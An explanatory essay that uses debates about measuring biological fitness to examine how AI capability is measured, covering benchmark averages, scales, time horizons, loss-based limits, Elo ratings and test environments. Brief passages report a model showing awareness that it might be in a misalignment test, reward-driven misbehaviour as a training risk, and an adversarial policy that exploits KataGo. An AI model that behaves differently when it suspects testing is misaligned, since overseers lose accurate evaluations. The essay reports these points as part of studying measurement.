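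The same circular reasoning is harder to spot in a longer argument. Suppose a forecaster defines general AI as AI that does half of all paid work, and argues that because general AI will arrive by 2035, half of all paid work will be automated by then. The conclusion only restates the premise. Another forecaster might test a system on a sample of tasks from fifty occupations, find that it completes 80% of them, and predict that employers in those occupations will hire fewer people over the next three years. This forecast is worth checking because it could be wrong. Employers may be slow to adopt the system, the law may require a human, or the sample may have missed the hardest part of the job.

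A definition can mention the economy without being circular. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this standard before any company used it, so its effects on employment would still be an open question. The definition resembles one that treats fitness as an organism's propensity to leave offspring rather than the number it actually leaves. In both cases, researchers still need a way to identify the ability or propensity without waiting for the outcome.

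### The billion-dollar objection

Another objection to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals is that money can increase this ability without making you more intelligent. If someone gives you a billion dollars, you can achieve far more of your goals almost anywhere, because you can hire engineers, lawyers and doctors to do what you can't.

One proposed solution is to divide what an agent achieves by the resources it uses. The billionaire achieves more but also spends more, so the ratio need not be higher. This captures part of what we mean by intelligence, since we are more impressed by a person who repairs an engine with a spanner than by one who buys a new car.

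The ratio gives odd results as a measure, though. Suppose one AI system solves 10 problems out of 100 for a total of $1, and another solves 60 for $100. The first solves 10 problems per dollar and the second only 0.6, so the first is rated far more intelligent, even if it could never solve an eleventh problem however much it spent. We also need to decide which resources to count and how to add them up, since money, time, electricity and training data have no natural common unit. And an agent may have earned its resources by being clever. If a system starts with $100 and makes a million by trading well, we shouldn't lower its score for having a million to spend.

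Biologists usually compare moths with access to the same food, treating the food supply as part of the environment, rather than dividing each moth's number of offspring by the food it ate. AI researchers can likewise compare systems on the same budget, or plot how much each system achieves as its budget grows. The first system above may be better at $1 and the second at $100. The billion dollars is then no special problem, because it changes the conditions for which your ability is defined, as soot does for a moth.

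With AI systems, it is harder to separate the agent from its resources. A person can't buy a larger brain, but the operator of an AI system can often buy it more computing power and let it work on a problem for longer. This could count as the system thinking harder or as the operator spending more money. A forecaster doesn't have to decide which, as long as the forecast includes the budget. Someone who wants to know what a large company will do with a system should test it with a large company's budget, because a test on a small budget may give a result that is far too low.

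## Averages and units

On the propensity view, an organism's fitness comes from a set of probabilities, one for each number of offspring it might leave. Biologists who want to predict how a population will change need to turn that set into a single number. The obvious choice is the average, which Brandon proposed in 1978. It is the sum of each possible number of offspring multiplied by its probability, so an organism with an even chance of leaving one offspring or three has a fitness of 2.

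AI researchers do much the same when they average a system's success rates over many tasks, and the average fails in both fields for the same mathematical reason.

### Good years and bad years

Brandon later gave a simple counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Organisms of type *a* leave two offspring every year. Those of type *b* leave one offspring in odd years and three in even years. Both types average two. If each type starts with one individual and parents die after breeding, after ten years *a* has 2^10 = 1,024 descendants and *b* has 3^5 = 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for *a*, which is only nine doublings.)

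The arithmetic mean is misleading here because it adds the yearly growth factors, while population growth multiplies them. The geometric mean also multiplies them. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, so for 1 and 3 it is √3, or about 1.73. A type that starts with one member and grows by that factor every year has 243 members after ten years. Similarly, an investor who gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of the money.

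The geneticist John Gillespie studied this effect in the 1970s. According to Pence and Ramsey's *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (2013), he concluded that when the environment fluctuates over time, the best measure of fitness is the geometric mean of the number of offspring. This is roughly the ordinary mean minus a penalty equal to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by twice the mean. Type *b* has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the approximation gives 1.75.

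The expected number of descendants can still mislead if biologists look further ahead, say ten years. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each year is good or bad for *b*. Its expected number of descendants after ten years is then 1,024, the same as for *a*. But a few very lucky histories account for much of that figure. If all ten years are good, which happens one time in 1,024, *b* has 59,049 descendants. If five are good, it has 243. Overall, *b* has only about a 17% chance of having more descendants than *a* after ten years, and the chance falls below 1% after a hundred.

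Variation does this much damage only when it affects all of a type's members at once. The arithmetic is different if *b*'s offspring vary with location instead of year, although the Stanford Encyclopedia claims that the same result holds. If half of *b*'s members live where each leaves one offspring, half live where each leaves three, and the young spread out evenly again, *b* doubles every year, just as *a* does. If the young stay where they were born, *b* grows even faster, because the families in the good places soon outnumber the rest. Gillespie found that variation between individuals in the same generation does carry a penalty when the size of the population is limited, but the penalty is about the variance divided by the population size, which is negligible among thousands of moths.

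### Brandon's correction term

John Beatty and Susan Finsen (the Susan Mills of the 1979 article) pointed out that the mean and variance are still not enough, because skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution, also matters. Suppose type *c* averages 1.5 offspring in four years out of five and 4 in the fifth, while type *d* averages 2.5 in four years and none in the fifth. Both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, like *b*. But *c* grows by a factor of about 1.82 a year, and *d* dies out in its first bad year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, selection sometimes even favours higher variance, for example when average numbers of offspring are low.

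In 1990, Brandon responded by subtracting a correction from the average:

A*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

Here A* is the fitness of organism O in environment E, the Qᵢ are the possible numbers of offspring, P(Qᵢ) is the probability of each, and σ² is the variance. The difficulty is *f*, a function that biologists can write down only after examining the particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that nobody could ever complete a general list of what belongs in *f*. Whenever one organism evolves a better way to reproduce, its competitors may evolve a counter-strategy, which can make some new feature of the distribution matter.

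Pence and Ramsey add two cases that no correction for variance or skew can handle. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all the offspring sterile. The age at which organisms reproduce also matters. If one type leaves two offspring at age one and another leaves two at age two, the first has 1,024 descendants after ten years and the second has 32.

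The formula's unspecified *f* need not be a problem for someone who is studying one population and knows in advance which *f* to use. If biologists choose *f* only afterwards, Rosenberg and Bouchard's complaint about "predictive" fitness applies.

### Pence and Ramsey's formula

Pence and Ramsey argue that these cases refute only the average, and leave the propensity view intact. They propose another way of turning the probabilities into a number:

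F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) · ln φ(ω, t) dω )

F is the organism's fitness. Each ω is one complete way its line of descendants could turn out, and the integral runs over the set of all these outcomes, which Pence and Ramsey call Ω. Pr(ω) is the probability of that outcome, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time *t*. The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so averaging gives the right answer for a quantity that grows by multiplication. Dividing by *t* gives the growth per unit of time, the limit extends this to the indefinitely long run, and exp undoes the logarithm.

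For type *a*, φ is always 2^t, so its logarithm divided by *t* is ln 2 and F is 2. For the coin-tossing type *b*, half the years contribute ln 3 and half contribute ln 1, which is zero, so F is √3. The fly with sterile offspring has an F of zero. The type that breeds at age one has an F of 2, and the type that breeds at age two has an F of about 1.41, because it takes two years to double.

The formula works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the line of descendants must always have some chance of surviving. Pence and Ramsey admit that this is biologically unrealistic. Even with that chance, any possibility of leaving no descendants pulls F down to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Every moth has some chance of dying without offspring, so taken literally, the formula gives every moth a fitness of zero. Pence and Ramsey suggest treating extinction as a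 fall below some small threshold, or adding some random variation to the model. Either may work for a type with thousands of members, but both seem unnatural for a single moth.

The random process behind the probabilities must also be stationary, meaning that the odds of good and bad years don't change over time. A third, more technical condition limits growth rates. Together, these conditions rule out chaotic populations and selection that depends on crowding, so Pence and Ramsey concede that the formula is not fully general. They refer readers to more elaborate models in a field called adaptive dynamics.

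Biologists had already derived the same quantity for whole populations. Pence and Ramsey cite a study of striped bass in the Potomac River in which it gave a highly accurate estimate of the average growth rate, though noisy data made the variance harder to estimate. They also show that over one generation, when the variance and skew are small, the formula reduces to Brandon's original average. Biologists who use the average in a steady environment therefore lose very little accuracy.

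### Tasks with many steps

Probabilities also multiply in AI tasks where every step must succeed. Suppose a ten-step task alternates between writing code and checking it. One system has an 80% chance of completing each step, so it finishes the whole task with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. Another system never fails at writing code but succeeds at checking it only 60% of the time. It also averages 80% per step, but it finishes with probability 0.6^5, or 7.8%. A benchmark that tested the steps separately and averaged the results would give both systems the same score.

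As with *b*'s good and bad places, it matters where the variation falls. Suppose a third system never fails a step in half of its tasks and has a 60% chance of completing each step in the other half. Its average per step is again 80%, but it completes all of the first half and almost none of the second. It therefore finishes about 50% of its tasks, nearly five times as many as the steady system.

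These figures assume that one failed step ruins the task. If the systems can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, the first finishes the task 66% of the time and the second 42%. If the ten steps are instead separate jobs, such as answering ten customers, the ordinary average is what a manager needs, because each system will satisfy about eight customers out of ten. To forecast from an average score, we therefore have to know how successes combine in the work we are forecasting.

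### Ratios, intervals and ranks

Even the right kind of average may not support the arithmetic people want to do with it. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale, such as finishing positions in a race, gives the order but not the size of the gaps. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere but ratios are meaningless, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank.

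An ordinal scale is enough to predict which of two AI systems will do better. To ask whether progress is speeding up, we need to compare the sizes of improvements, which requires at least an interval scale.

Relative fitness is on a ratio scale. The reference type has a fitness of 1, and a type that leaves no offspring has a fitness of 0. Ratios multiply, so if *y* leaves 10% more offspring than *x*, and *z* leaves 10% more than *y*, then *z* should leave 21% more than *x*. In *The measurement theory of fitness* (2010), the biologist Günter Wagner showed how to derive such a scale from pairwise competitions between types. The results have to combine in roughly this way. If they don't, biologists learn that the types interact or that their fitness depends on how common they are.

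No measure of AI capability has a unit as useful as this. The most familiar measure, percentage correct, is a ratio scale for answers, since 80% is twice as many right answers as 40%, but equal gains in answers needn't reflect equal gains in ability. On MMLU, for example, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, random guessing scores 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025.

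Epoch AI corrects for such limits on some benchmarks by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. On MMLU, with a ceiling of 93%, this would turn GPT-4's score into about 90% and GPT-4.1's into about 96%. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the error rate falls by just over a quarter on the raw scores and by well over half on the corrected ones. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but the size of the improvement depends on which questions we think a perfect system could get right.

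Statistical models can place many benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI's index does, but someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit. If we add ten to every system's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, the model predicts the same scores, so calling one system twice as capable as another is meaningless. Differences between systems mean more, but only if the model uses the right S-shaped curve to relate capability to scores. We could stretch the top of the scale, bend the curve to match, and fit the data equally well. Epoch AI has described average progress at the frontier as about 0.6 units a year, and explained the size of that gain by comparing it to roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

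*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing can matter. Zhu used a scale of this kind to adjust the price of AI services for their quality, and estimated that the adjusted price was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu left out the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed (its agreement with the old ranking was 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year. The possible leaks would therefore matter mainly to forecasters who need the rate of change rather than just the ranking.

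### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon does have a familiar unit. METR collects tasks of many different lengths, measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and records how often an AI system completes it. It then fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success *p* falls as the length of the task *t* increases:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

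The slope's effect is easier to see in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours, and each doubling of a task's length halves its odds. Its odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Suppose a second system has a 50% horizon of three hours, and each doubling cuts its odds to a quarter. Its odds are 4 to 1 at an hour and a half, so that is its 80% horizon. The first system has the longer horizon at 50% but the second has the longer one at 80%, so which system has the longer time horizon depends on the probability of success chosen.

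The gap grows when the work requires higher reliability. A company that needs 99% reliability could give the first system tasks of about two and a half minutes and the second tasks of about 18 minutes. These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the risk of a fatal mistake were instead constant for every minute of work, as in the ten-step task, any system's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon.

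Hours are on a ratio scale, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but that doesn't make the system twice as capable. If a horizon doubles every six months, progress looks steady when measured in doublings and ever faster when measured in hours. Longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so a longer horizon may reflect greater expertise as well as persistence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) warned that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

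### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If a passage has two tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

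Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and developers measure its loss at the end of this stage. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A week later, Sam Altman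 and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for companies to agree on such limits, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI also published its own figures, which are listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast depends on a weak link between log-perplexity and particular capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale.

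*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. But this doesn't mean that capability was growing seven times faster. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's systems improved greatly through later stages of training. Some of the acceleration could also be an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text from its own code and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

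Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026, according to 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's.

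Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss mainly because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures for four OpenAI models illustrate this. The index used here is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. So loss does not even rank models reliably when they have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. A biologist would have the same trouble measuring moths' fitness by how many reached adulthood while ignoring how many eggs they laid.

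Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate the measure. They could make a model's loss look worse, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, without weakening the finished product. A low score on a capability index would be harder to fake, since a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about a strong one.

The remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness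 that it might be in a test. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including a capability index and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, would still improve under a limit on loss. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast among reasoning models built on pretrained models of equal perplexity as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Results were similar with perplexity measured on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. Ivanov was unsure whether they would hold for the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit on perplexity led those companies to put all their effort into the stages after pretraining.

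## Which environment a measurement refers to

Even with a suitable average and a sensible unit, a fitness value or a test score still needs a reference environment. Someone has to decide where one environment ends and the next begins, and how much weight each condition gets. Averaging over every possible environment doesn't avoid the choice, because that average needs weights too. Biologists have argued over how to make these choices since at least the 1950s, and their mistakes are easy to repeat when measuring AI.

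### Brandon's three environments

Robert Brandon distinguished three senses of "environment". *Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection* (Jeler 2024) explains them with the example of plants on a hill. The external environment is everything outside the organisms, living or not. The ecological environment includes only the features that affect how many offspring a given type can expect to leave. The selective environment is narrower still and includes only the features that change the types' fitness relative to one another.

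Suppose plants of type X leave 20 seedlings each on the sunny side of a hill and 10 on the shady side, while plants of type Y leave 10 and 5. The two sides are different ecological environments, because both types do worse in the shade. But X leaves twice as many seedlings as Y on both sides, so the hill is a single selective environment. If Y left only 2 seedlings in the shade, X would leave twice as many as Y on the sunny side and five times as many on the shady side, and the hill would contain two selective environments.

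In the first case, the shade matters to someone who wants to know how many plants there will be, but not to someone who only wants to know whether X will replace Y. *The loci of environmental adaptation in a model eukaryote* gives an idea of how much the ecological environment alone can change a measurement. The growth rate of one yeast strain, measured in 233 environments, ranged from 0.68 to 1.06 times its rate in a standard laboratory medium. These figures show how hard each environment is for that strain, but not which of two strains would outcompete the other there.

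AI scores work the same way. Doubling the time limit on a test may raise two systems' scores without changing which one leads. In that case, a leaderboard that leaves out the time limit would still rank them correctly, but nobody could interpret the scores themselves.

### Too coarse and too fine

The grove snail, *Cepaea nemoralis*, can be pink, brown or yellow, and thrushes tend to eat the snails that stand out. In the 1950s, Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard in England and Maxime Lamotte in France disagreed about how far selection, rather than chance, explained which colours were common where. Millstein (2014), in *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, recounts one of their quarrels. Cain and Sheppard objected to Lamotte's large colonies because a large colony usually covers several kinds of background, so the effects of selection in its different parts tend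 to cancel out. (Lamotte answered that the larger areas were no more varied than the smaller ones.)

Suppose that 60% of yellow snails and 40% of brown ones survive on grass, and that the reverse is true on dead leaves. If each colour is split evenly between the two backgrounds, a biologist who pools the results will find that 50% of each colour survived, and may conclude that colour doesn't matter. Yet on each background, 60% of the badly camouflaged snails died, compared with 40% of the others.

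Abrams argues that the obvious remedy, dividing the environment more finely, brings back the tautology problem. As Demski also noted, each individual in effect has its own environment. Even genetically identical plants in the same experimental plot do unequally well because of tiny differences in soil and water. If we describe an organism's circumstances in enough detail, Abrams argues, almost nothing is left to chance. The only number of offspring the organism could leave is then the number it does leave, so its fitness is just its realised fitness.

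Abrams's answer is to let the research question set the range. Once biologists choose a population and a period, they have implicitly chosen the conditions that count, since a population meets more kinds of weather in a century than in a year. Two biologists who choose different periods may get different values for the same type and both be right. (The conditions also have to keep recurring. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, point out that an average over light and dark woods is a poor guide once the woods have darkened for good.)

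Dividing an environment into parts can hide selection even when each part is still much larger than a single organism's surroundings. Jeler adapts a case from Brandon in which insects lay their eggs on two species of plant. Larvae of types A and B survive equally well on any given plant, but both do better on the first species. Type A lays 80% of its eggs there and type B only 50%. If half the larvae survive on the first species and a fifth on the second, 44% of A's larvae survive and 35% of B's. A biologist who studied each plant species separately would find no difference between the types, because A's advantage comes from where it lays its eggs.

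Brandon's rule is to compare types only within a single selective environment, one where their relative fitness stays roughly constant. Millstein objects that the rule doesn't tell biologists where to draw the environment's boundary, and proposes drawing it around the organisms that compete and breed with one another, however varied their surroundings. Jeler doesn't think this objection refutes the rule, but agrees that nobody can apply it without first identifying the populations.

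Both sides accept that how organisms move around makes a difference, and for prediction this matters more than the dispute. The ecologist Richard Levins called a patchy environment fine-grained if each organism passes through many patches in its life, and coarse-grained if each organism stays in one. Other things being equal, the type that does best on average should take over a fine-grained environment, while a different specialist can persist in each patch of a coarse-grained one.

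A similar difference matters to companies that buy AI systems. Suppose a company receives equal numbers of billing and technical enquiries. One system resolves 90% of billing enquiries and 50% of technical ones, and another resolves 75% of both. If the company wants a single system, it should buy the second, which resolves 75% of all enquiries, while the first resolves 70%. If it can send each enquiry to the better system for that kind, it should buy both and will resolve 82.5%. The company can use the average scores to decide what to buy only if it wants a single system.

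### Transplant experiments

Biologists can test how much an environment matters by moving organisms. In a common-garden experiment, they raise organisms from different places side by side. If mountain plants stay shorter than valley plants in the same garden, the difference is probably inherited and not an effect of mountain weather. A reciprocal transplant adds a second garden, so that each population grows in both places. If the valley plants outperform the mountain plants in the valley, biologists need the mountain garden to tell whether the valley plants are better in general or only at home.

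In *A Quantitative Survey of Local Adaptation and Fitness Trade-Offs*, Hereford (2009) gathered 74 reciprocal-transplant studies, 50 of them on plants and 21 on animals. The survey excluded greenhouse and laboratory work and measured fitness by survival and reproduction, not growth. For each pair of populations at a site, Hereford subtracted the foreign population's fitness from the native's and divided by the average fitness at that site. Over 777 comparisons, the natives' fitness advantage averaged 45% of the site average. Natives were at least as fit as foreigners in 71% of comparisons and fitter in 65%.

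Foreign populations did better than local ones about three times in ten. Hereford suspects that genetic drift often stops populations from adapting fully to their own environments. Results could also change with the weather or the season, and some local populations did better than the foreign ones in one year and worse in another.

The survey also shows that a result at one site can be a poor guide to the result at another. In 48% of the paired comparisons, each population had the higher fitness at its own site, and in 43% the same population had the higher fitness at both. Predicting that the winner at one site would also win at the other would therefore have been right slightly less often than a coin toss. The correlation between a population's advantage at home and its advantage away was −0.14, too weak to predict either from the other with much accuracy. This is a severe test, because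 the second site was always the rival's home, and researchers tend to choose populations that they expect to be locally adapted. Trade-offs were stronger where the sites differed more, but measured differences between sites, such as elevation or predation, explained only 4% of the variation in home advantage. Even a long description of an environment may therefore omit the features that matter.

### From trait to performance to fitness

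A transplant can show that a population does better somewhere, but not which traits are responsible. Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, proposed finding out in two steps. Biologists would first measure how a trait affects performance, meaning a score in some ecologically relevant activity such as running or swallowing prey. They would then measure how performance affects fitness. If the trait matters only through that one activity, the two results multiply:

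selection gradient = performance gradient × fitness gradient

The selection gradient is the expected change in relative fitness per unit of a trait, with all other traits held constant. The performance gradient is the change in performance per unit of the trait, and the fitness gradient is the change in relative fitness per unit of performance.

Arnold's example was a snake's jaw, which has to stretch around its prey. Suppose each extra millimetre of jawbone lets a snake swallow prey 2 grams heavier, and each extra gram of prey raises its relative fitness by 0.03. The selection gradient is then 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 per millimetre. If a longer jaw also slows the snake's strike, and the same calculation gives −0.02 per millimetre for that effect, the total gradient is 0.04 per millimetre.

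The split is useful because biologists can measure swallowing in a laboratory in an afternoon, whereas to measure the fitness gradient they must follow snakes in the wild and count their young. Arnold admitted that nobody had yet completed both steps, so the snake example was partly hypothetical. The laboratory step can also mislead. Irschick reviewed studies of how fast animals move and found that animals often reach very different speeds in the laboratory and in nature, so an animal's best performance may not be the one that affects its survival.

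An AI benchmark measures performance in Arnold's sense. Developers constantly study the first step, from a system's design to its score. Forecasters of economic effects also need to know the second step, from the score to its value in use, which may be close to zero. Faster coding does little for a team that spends most of its week waiting for approvals, just as a stronger jaw does nothing for a snake that never meets large prey.

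### Rivals as part of the environment

An organism's competitors are part of its environment, and they can make relative fitness non-transitive. In work published in 1983, the biologists Paquin and Adams grew baker's yeast on scarce glucose and compared successive clones that had taken over the population. *Hunger Artists*, a later yeast study, recounts that in some of these populations a clone could beat its immediate predecessor but lose to an earlier one.

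In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) traced how yeast in a 1,000-generation experiment came to lose to its distant ancestor. The original yeast carried a "killer" virus, which makes its host release a toxin and also protects the host from it. As the yeast's own genes improved, the virus lost first the toxin and then the protection, because damaged viruses outcompeted intact ones inside the cells. Losing the protection did the yeast no harm while none of its neighbours made the toxin, but it was fatal in competition with the ancestor, which still made it. Nearly half of the roughly 140 populations in the experiment acquired beneficial mutations in both yeast and virus, so selection at two levels was common, although this doesn't mean that half of them evolved to lose to their ancestor.

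A commentary by Greig and Ono (2021), *Failure to progress*, presents the result as confirmation that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if we measure fitness against the ancestor, but the yeast improved at each step relative to the neighbours it had at the time.

If pairwise advantages combine as Wagner's scale requires, biologists can compare two strains by measuring each against a common competitor and subtracting the results. A strain with a 10% advantage over the competitor should lead one with a 4% advantage by about 6%. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested this subtraction on sets of three strains, mainly where one strain made up almost all or almost none of the population. For several combinations the predicted advantage was clearly wrong, typically by around 20% too high or too low, so biologists relying on the common competitor could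 predict the wrong winner.

Elo ratings, which chess players and AI researchers use to rank competitors, depend on the same subtraction. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Because only the difference matters, if A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, A has to be 400 above C. No set of ratings can represent a cycle.

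Cycles do occur among game-playing programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

When wins form a cycle, Elo ratings can depend on the mix of opponents in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If one copy of each plays the others, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. If the pool instead contains one A, one C and eight copies of B, A wins 73% of its games and C only 27%, though neither has changed. A then gets the highest rating and C the lowest, and Elo gives A about an 87% chance of beating C, when its real chance is 20%.

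Elo is still useful, since a strong chess program will beat a beginner whoever else is in the pool. It's least reliable for close rivals with different styles, and for opponents designed to exploit a particular weakness. The same caution applies to leaderboards that turn people's votes between two chatbots' answers into Elo-style ratings, where the reference environment includes the voters, their questions and the other chatbots.

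### What makes up an AI test environment

Most benchmarks have no opponent, but a tester still has many conditions to specify.

| Part of the environment | What to specify | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Where they come from and how much each counts | A system may do well on reports and badly on animation |
| Tools | Web search, a calculator, software for running code or editing files | Without video software, a system can't check a video |
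| Scaffolding | The program around the model that stores its notes, runs its commands and tells it to continue | Poor scaffolding may lose the first hour's work |
| Budget | Time, money and computing power | A long task may stop halfway |
| Attempts | How many tries the system gets, and who picks the best | Five tries at 30% each give an 83% chance of at least one success |
| Human help | Who explains the task, answers questions or corrects mistakes | One answer may prevent a wasted day |

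These parts interact. The 83% assumes that the tries are independent, and it helps a customer only if somebody can tell which try succeeded. That is much harder when five legal opinions disagree than when a program either runs or crashes.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that without an agreed definition, everybody uses their own measurements, and hopes that a universal one will allow fair comparisons. But a shared definition would leave much of the problem unsolved, because two companies could accept it and still test their models with different scaffolding.

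A reciprocal transplant would help more here. Suppose company P reports 70% for its model and company Q reports 68%, each using its own scaffolding. A tester swaps them and finds that P's model scores 60% in Q's scaffolding and Q's model scores 55% in P's. Each model beats the other in its own company's scaffolding, 70 to 55 and 68 to 60, so the two-point lead in the published scores is weak evidence that P's model is better. If P's model had scored higher in both, a buyer with different scaffolding would have had more reason to choose it. AI researchers can run this swap far more easily than biologists can move plants up a mountain.

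### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks of paid work show how much results can differ between two reasonable environments. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. On GDPval, the work of OpenAI's GPT-5 was as good as or better than a human professional's in 38.8% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects to an acceptable standard. The top scores were also far apart, at 47.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval and 2.5% for an agent called Manus on the Remote Labor Index. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on GDPval, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5%. Developers have since released much stronger systems, but these early results make a good comparison because the same model was tested on both benchmarks within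 weeks.

Part of the explanation is that the two benchmarks sample different work. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, including law, nursing and accountancy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and most ask for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and the system receives the instructions and reference files at the start. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects took about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and many involve animation, architectural drawings, product design or video games. AI systems in 2025 could write a competent report, but they were poor at using design software and checking how a three-dimensional model looked.

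The scoring also differs. GDPval's graders compare a human's work with an AI's without knowing which is which, then say which they prefer or call it a tie. An AI report with a mistake can still win if the human's report is worse. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a reasonable client would accept the whole project as at least as good as the freelancer's, so a single file that won't open may cause the project to fail even if the other files are good.

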